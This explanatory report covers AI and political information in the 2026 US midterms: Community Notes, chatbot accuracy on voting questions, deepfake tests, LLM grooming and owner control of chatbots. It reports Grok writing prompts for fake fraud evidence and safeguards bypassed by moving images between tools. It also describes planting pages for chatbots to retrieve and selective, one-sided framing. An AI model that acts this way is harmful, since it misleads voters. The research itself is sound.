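The note prevents 23% of a post's total reposts if half of them come before the note, and about 9% if 80% do. X's paper does not report what share come before the note. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite evidence that notes may arrive too late to make a decisive difference.

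Most misleading posts about elections never get a note. Two weeks before the 2026 midterms, NewsGuard examined 189 posts that repeated false claims about them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that 13 of the posts, or 6.9%, had a visible note. One post that presented an extension of voting hours in Dallas as proof of fraud stayed uncorrected for seven months and got 270,000 views. The sample covered only partisan claims that NewsGuard had already debunked, so the share of posts with notes may be higher for other subjects.

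If those 189 posts were equally popular and half of their spread came before any note, the notes reduced the total spread of the false claims by about 1.6% (0.069 × 0.5 × 0.46). If the notes had appeared after only a quarter of the spread, the reduction would have been 2.4%. Putting notes on half of the posts would have raised it to 11.5%, even if the notes appeared no sooner than they did.

AI writers have not solved this problem, because a lack of notes is not the main cause. DiResta built an AI writer for the midterms and describes the results in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. People and AI systems proposed more than a hundred notes on the most popular posts spreading a false story that the Senate candidate James Talarico had been in a mental institution. About 2% of those notes were visible when she checked. Her own note had received five ratings. She also found that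 raters often vote down well-established facts that are inconvenient for their side.

Her writer had trouble finding evidence too. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so the writer often had to wait for a journalist to repeat what an election official had already published. And because X limits writers whose notes seldom succeed, she also had it write about health. Its notes on harmless questions, such as what causes body odour, did well, but its notes on the safety of COVID vaccines met with hostility. The limits save raters' time, but they also give writers a reason to avoid the most disputed claims.

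AI notes do somewhat better than human ones on divisive subjects. In Purnell's data, 15.8% of AI notes about politics became visible, compared with 5.7% of human notes. Better wording and sources may win over some raters who would reject a clumsier note. But DiResta cites a study of 1.9 million notes in 13 countries that concluded the system struggles with polarising subjects because of the consensus rule itself. X could show more notes by lowering the threshold, but some would then have support from only one side, and the readers who most need a correction would have less reason to trust it.

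Other platforms are adopting the same model while cutting back on professional fact-checking. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports that Meta began testing its own version of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026, although its Oversight Board had said that such notes were not an adequate replacement for fact-checking. AI writers rely on the work of professionals more than human writers do. In Li and Bakker's study, 7.7% of AI notes cited Reuters and 3.9% cited the fact-checking site Snopes, compared with 1.6% and 0.7% of human notes. If platforms stop paying for fact-checks and fewer are published as a result, AI writers will have less evidence to cite.

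## Chatbots as a source of political information

People choose what to ask a chatbot, usually in private, and nobody else checks the answer before they read it. Community Notes differ in that volunteers must approve them before they appear, and they are shown under posts people are already reading.

In February 2026, 49% of American adults used AI chatbots and 24% used them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. The share using chatbots was 33% in 2024, but Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* notes that Pew changed the wording of its question between the surveys. The most common use was searching for information (42% of adults), while 13% used chatbots to get news.

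### How many voters ask about elections

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October, and 8% said they were using chatbots to find information about the 2026 midterm elections (*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026). The share was 11% among people under 50 and 4% among older people. Most of the chatbot users wanted to know where candidates stood (76%) or whether something they had heard was accurate (71%). Fewer wanted suggestions about how to vote (40%, or about 3% of all adults).

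Other surveys produced higher figures, partly because their questions differed. CSIS's *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?* cites a survey in which 9% of respondents planned to research the midterms with language models, and a British survey in which 9% had used chatbots for political information. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) describes a May poll in which 15% of registered voters planned to ask chatbots about politics. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports the highest figure, two in five Americans, from a survey about "AI tools" in general, which some respondents may have taken to include search engines.

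Search engines probably explain much of the gap. About 60% of adults say they read the AI summaries above search results, and The Standard (2026) reports a survey in which roughly two in five voters had received election details from such a summary. Many of these people never decided to consult an AI. They also see less of the material behind the answer. Search Engine Journal cites a Pew study in which people clicked on an ordinary search result 8% of the time when a summary appeared and 15% when none did.

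Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that between 5% and 18% of chatbot queries were political in two datasets, one from Grok and one of conversations donated by ChatGPT users. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that most of these people wanted facts and few asked whom to vote for. The figures count queries, so a few enthusiasts could account for many of the political ones. People who use Grok or donate their conversations may also be unusually interested in politics.

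Trust in chatbots is still low. In the survey reported by The Standard, only 1% of respondents considered AI their most credible source of election information. Beth Barnes forecast an assistant that half its users would trust more than their friends, but American voters are far from that level of trust.

### Whether the answers are right

Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton University, tested chatbots and Google's AI summaries with questions about who can vote and when, where and how to do so. Bode and Groome report that about 92% to 95% of the answers were accurate, although some models refused to answer. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese, so voters who ask in Spanish are more likely to get wrong answers.

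Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, got worse results in October, when it found that 13.9% of chatbot answers about voting procedures were outdated or inaccurate, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Errors in 5.9% of answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

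Accuracy varied more by chatbot than by question. On voting procedures, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude once gave registration deadlines for voters in a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic responded that the researchers had used its programming interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that they had compared it with the ordinary website and found similar results.

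A third study, by the start-up Forum AI, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers to election questions. This sounds incompatible with Greene's result, but a long answer has many chances to be wrong. If an answer contains ten claims and each has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

or 40%. A voter who needs only the date of the election may not be affected by a mistake elsewhere in the answer. Some of Forum AI's examples were serious, though. AFP reports that Gemini gave 3 November as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real one.

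The Pew figures imply that about 3.2% of adults used a chatbot for practical information about registering or voting (40% of the 8%). If each asked one question and 5.9% of the answers were seriously misleading, roughly 2 adults in 1,000 received a seriously misleading answer. Some would have checked elsewhere, and the errors would not all have hurt the same party. The number would be much larger if search summaries made similar errors, because many more people read them.

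An answer can also mislead by leaving something out. CyberScoop reports that when researchers asked ChatGPT who was running in primaries for governor, its list was incomplete 88.9% of the time. A voter who saw such a list might conclude that nobody else was running. Links to a state election website, which the researchers considered the most useful thing an answer could contain, appeared less than 40% of the time.

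Many of these errors look fixable, because election offices already publish the correct information. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a connection between ChatGPT and Democracy Works, an organisation that works with state and local officials to compile deadlines and polling places. There are no official answers to other political questions, such as which candidate would do more for the economy.

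### The Brennan Center's tests

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested whether chatbots would endorse false claims about elections, whether AI tools would make fake evidence for those claims, and whether chatbots would recognise that evidence as AI-made.

For the first test, researchers used the profiles and posts of real election deniers to write questions for six chatbots: Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Perplexity's Sonar. The questions covered familiar theories about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by non-citizens. Lawrence Norden, one of the study's seven authors, had expected the chatbots to give in when challenged, since they tend to flatter their users. He says in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that every chatbot disputed every theory, even after repeated challenges. They often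 also praised the user's patriotism, which Norden thinks may make the correction easier to accept.

The details were less reliable. A third of responses had a factual error, a third had a broken link or misleading citation, and half had at least one of these problems. For example, Claude correctly rejected the idea that one bribed election worker could rig an election, but added that ballots are counted only when party observers are present, which no state requires. A sceptical user who spotted that mistake might dismiss the whole answer. Many of the links were broken because the Trump administration had taken down the government pages they led to.

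A separate test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation based in London, supports the main result. ISD put ordinary and deliberately misleading questions to six models and collected 2,400 responses. Its *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that no model affirmed the misleading claims more than 4% of the time. Meta's Muse Spark gave vague or hedged replies to 22% of those claims, and Gemini to 18%.

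As in the debunking experiments, old theories are an easier test than new ones. Norden answers that election conspiracy theories rarely change much. A new rumour about a particular county will probably repeat an old story about postal ballots or late-night deliveries. This argument is less reassuring for rumours about individual candidates, which can be entirely new.

The second test produced much worse results. The researchers asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for generating fake evidence of election fraud. Most refused, but Grok complied and pointed out that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. In later runs, it still wrote the prompts but no longer gave this reason.

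With these prompts, every image, video or audio tool the researchers tried produced at least some convincing fakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes fakes of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive. Some tools added official seals or the names of real officials that the researchers had not requested.

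Safeguards often failed because a user could move from one model to another. A slower version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only if it was labeled as fictional, but a faster version removed the label on request. A tool from Runway, a video and image company, replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary letters. When the researchers uploaded the result to Gemini and asked it to put the ballots back, it did.

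For the third test, the researchers showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, even about images they had made themselves. Some falsely claimed that the picture showed a real event and credited it to a real photographer. NewsGuard found the same weakness with 20 videos made with OpenAI's Sora, after removing their visible watermark. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that Grok missed 95% of them, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. Many people use chatbots to check what they have seen elsewhere, so a chatbot that calls a fake real does more harm than one that says it can't tell.

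A California law that took effect on 2 August requires companies to attach records of origin to AI-made images. In *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, Ahmed (2026) found that most chatbots did not check for these records. Gemini was the exception, according to Norden. It read the data, became more accurate, and told users that the data was only one piece of evidence. Other companies' chatbots could presumably do the same, since reading a label is much easier than detecting an unlabelled fake.

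The researchers repeated the image test on six generators in October, and *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) concluded that only one company had made real improvements. ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. Safeguards can therefore weaken as well as improve between versions, and an evaluation may be out of date within months.

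### Planting material for chatbots to find

An outsider who wants a chatbot to repeat a claim can try to get the claim into the model's training data, where it competes with everything else written on the subject, or into the web pages the chatbot retrieves when someone asks a question. The second way is quicker, and a few pages may be enough if nobody else has written about the subject.

The best-known suspected case of LLM grooming is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, which is one reason to suspect that their content is meant for machines. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

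Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues disputed the size of the effect later that year in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They collected 416 answers from four chatbots and found that 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. The references appeared mostly in answers on subjects with little reliable coverage. They concluded that chatbots were vulnerable to gaps in the available information, and they saw little sign of successful manipulation.

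The two studies used different questions, which accounts for some of the difference in their results. NewsGuard's method includes neutral questions, leading questions and requests to write false articles, so it measures how a chatbot behaves when someone pushes it towards a falsehood, which most voters who ask a question are not trying to do. Neither study shows that the network changed what any model learned in training.

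Later results suggest that chatbots have improved but remain vulnerable to new claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots did well, though the summaries in Microsoft's Bing search engine mostly failed. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all the chatbots pointed out the false premise.

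Chatbots did worse with a rumour that had only just appeared. In late October, a video that was probably altered with AI seemed to show a former student accusing James Talarico of sexual misconduct. AFP reports that the claim had the hallmarks of a Russian campaign, and that Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated it when NewsGuard tested them. When AFP tried again after fact-checks had spread, the tools cited them. Microsoft said that little reliable information had been available at first.

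This fits the idea of gaps better than the idea of a poisoned model. If a few pages can fill a gap for a day, an attacker doesn't need millions of articles, and the day before an election could be enough. Defenders can also fill gaps by quickly publishing a clear denial, or developers can have the chatbot tell users that the claim is unconfirmed.

AI systems could also make a planted claim look better supported than it is. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* describes how one system might pick up a fictional story about a company's collapse and include it in a report, which other systems then read and repeat. A chatbot that later searched for confirmation would find several sources, all based on the same fiction.

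### Campaigning for the chatbot's answer

Political campaigns have begun openly trying to influence chatbots' answers. On the left, the group Run for Something has launched CampSight, which tracks language models' answers about candidates and issues and recommends ways to change them. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation has studied which sources the models cite most. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," said its director, Eric Wilson, as quoted by The Standard.

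NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. When he asked about immigration, the chatbot could summarise the record of the sitting senator, Shelley Moore Capito, but found less detailed material from her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson. A campaign that learned of such a gap could publish a full statement of its position, and the next voter to ask would get a better answer.

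A campaign could write flattering posts under false names on sites that chatbots cite. Forum AI found that chatbots often relied on poor sources such as Reddit threads. People reading a thread can see that the posts come from anonymous strangers, but they can easily miss this when a chatbot confidently restates what the posts say.

Candidates' efforts to optimise their material for chatbots are likely to be most effective in small races. One more page changes little for a presidential candidate, who is the subject of thousands of articles, but a candidate for county office may have only their own website and one local news story. Voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots in such races because the news covers them so thinly. If both candidates optimise their material equally well, voters may still get little independent information.

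### How an owner can change the answers

The company that runs a chatbot has much more direct control. Before each conversation, its software gives the model written instructions, called a system prompt, which users normally do not see. Changing one line can alter millions of answers within minutes, without retraining the model. The company can also change the model itself through post-training, or adjust which websites its search tool prioritizes.

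On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

In July, xAI made authorised changes to Grok. The New York Times reported that Grok had named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day, Grok named low fertility rates as the biggest threat. That week xAI also apologised after Grok praised Hitler. The company removed an instruction telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, and later blamed other instructions for leading Grok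 to echo extremist posts.

The July episodes show that an owner has considerable control over a chatbot's answers, though that control can be imprecise. Musk could change a single answer overnight, but xAI evidently did not intend its chatbot to praise Hitler. A company that wanted to shift its users' politics would need to avoid such conspicuous side effects.

The public noticed the May change within hours because it was crude and Grok was replying in public. In a private conversation, a user sees only the answers they receive and has nothing to compare them with. Publishing the system prompt helps, but it doesn't reveal changes made in training. Rafael Batista, a Johns Hopkins University researcher quoted by NPR, points out that companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources.

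A company can influence its chatbot's answers without intending to. In ISD's tests, Meta's Muse Spark was the only model that tended to cite social media, particularly Facebook and Instagram, which Meta also owns. Meta may have decided to promote its own platforms, or the model may cite them simply because Meta has easy access to their data. In both cases, what Muse Spark's users read depends on what people post on Meta's sites.

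### Power over information when every answer is true

If a few assistants filtered most political information, whoever controlled them would have great power, because every answer leaves out most of what is true. This would hold even if companies fixed all the errors and nobody planted false claims.

An AI assistant could give every user a one-sided picture of a candidate without saying anything false. If there are ten true and relevant facts about the candidate, five favourable and five unfavourable, and an answer has room for three, then 10 of the 120 possible selections include only favourable facts. The assistant could always use one of those 10, and choose only unfavourable facts about the opponent. It could also influence which issues people think about by mentioning crime more often than housing in its morning summary.

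Newspapers make similar choices, but their readers can all see the same front page, and rival papers and politicians can criticise it. An assistant may give each person a different answer. If it also searches the web, reads a person's messages and manages their appointments, it is involved in much more of their life than a newspaper is. The company's rules then determine what that person can easily find or do, although no voter has approved those rules and few people know them.

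A long relationship adds to this power. Someone could rely on an assistant for years before a new owner bought the company and changed how the assistant behaved. The new owner would inherit the trust the assistant had earned, and users might not notice the change.

Even if its present owner is scrupulously fair, a chatbot company would still be able to favour one side, and citizens would depend on its restraint. Governments might also put pressure on the company, since officials can pressure three firms more easily than hundreds of newsrooms.

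*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* warns that, even without bad intentions, views outside the mainstream may become harder to find if most people rely on systems trained on overlapping data for similar goals. Those systems may frame problems and weigh evidence in the same way. A shared mistake would also be hard to notice. If three assistants each err on 5% of questions and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on about one question in 8,000. If they copy the same source, all three could be wrong on one in 20.

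Fewer clicks could make this worse over time. Publishers that lose readers to AI summaries have less money for reporting, which leaves assistants with less original material to summarise. The fall from 15% to 8% is some evidence of this risk, though it does not show how much income publishers have lost.

Chatbots are still far from being the usual way to learn about politics. Only 8% of adults told Pew that they used them for the midterms, and most people who consult one also have friends, television and other websites. The argument is about what would follow if that changed. The rapid growth in general use makes such a change possible, but people may keep turning to other sources on subjects where they don't trust AI.

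### Competition, open models and audits

One reply to concerns about bias is that users can leave a biased assistant for one of several others. According to Pew figures reported by Search Engine Journal, 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. Companies that lose users' trust also lose money, and journalists can compare their products.

Competition among chatbots corrects bias only if users notice the bias and dislike it. Batista warns that a chatbot may select information that reinforces the way a user already leans, leaving them more confident without having learned much. Companies competing for approval could all build chatbots that do this, and dissatisfied users would move to whichever one agreed with them most. Switching also becomes harder once a chatbot holds years of a person's history. Rules that let people take this history to a rival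 would make switching easier, although earlier digital markets tended to end up with a few dominant firms.

Open-weight models offer a stronger guarantee against sudden changes. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy, such as a library, newspaper or voter, controls its instructions, and the developer cannot alter the copy remotely. As capable models become cheaper to run, more organisations could offer their own assistants. But a downloaded model still reflects the choices its developer made in training, and it needs a search service to learn about recent news. Most people will probably keep using whatever assistant came with their phone or search engine.

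Audits can expose a bias that individual users can't see. An auditor can put the same question to several assistants, change only the candidate's party, and compare the answers. But the sample must be large enough to detect a small bias. ISD collected 400 responses from each model. If about half of those favoured one side, the margin of error would be roughly 5 percentage points, so the audit could easily miss a tilt of 2 or 3 points. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take about 9,600 responses, which is practical when software asks the questions and helps to grade the answers.

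Answers tailored to individual users are harder to audit. Auditors can invent users, but they cannot easily reproduce someone's years of conversation with an assistant, and people have good reason not to share those conversations. The dispute over Claude's results also shows that a company can argue that testers did not see the real product. Auditors would need access to the version people actually use and would have to repeat their tests after each update.

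*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* proposes making an AI assistant's answers easier to check. On request, the assistant would list its evidence, explain how it weighed conflicting sources and state what would change its conclusion. A voter could then see, for example, that a summary of a candidate's record relied entirely on the candidate's website. The paper acknowledges that a model's explanation may be plausible without matching how the model reached its answer, and that users may trust an answer more just because it comes with an explanation.

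### Assistants that work for the user

The most ambitious response is to build AI assistants that serve only the person using them. Such an assistant could search many platforms, rank the results by the user's criteria and warn the user when another system seemed to be manipulating them. This would use AI to counter the concentration of power, since each citizen would have a filter that no platform controlled.

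Someone still has to pay for such an assistant. Advertising gives the company running it a reason to hold users' attention, and funding from a party or a government would raise doubts about whose interests it serves. Subscriptions avoid these conflicts but could leave poorer voters with assistants that serve them less well. Public libraries or charities might run assistants, perhaps with the open-weight models described above, but they would need lasting funds and some protection from political interference.

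An assistant that is loyal to its user can still leave that user poorly informed. Some people would ask their assistant to hide everything that contradicts their views, and a perfectly loyal assistant would do it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* suggests that an assistant could add important context by default and leave the final decision to the user. This is a compromise, because whoever decides which context is important regains some of the power that loyalty to the user was meant to remove.

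The paper therefore also recommends supporting sources outside any assistant, including journalists, librarians and protected collections of material that people have checked. It favours decentralised, accountable systems that are open to revision over those owned by a single organisation. A voter who could compare two assistants from different developers and a local newspaper would be much better able to notice what one of them had left out.
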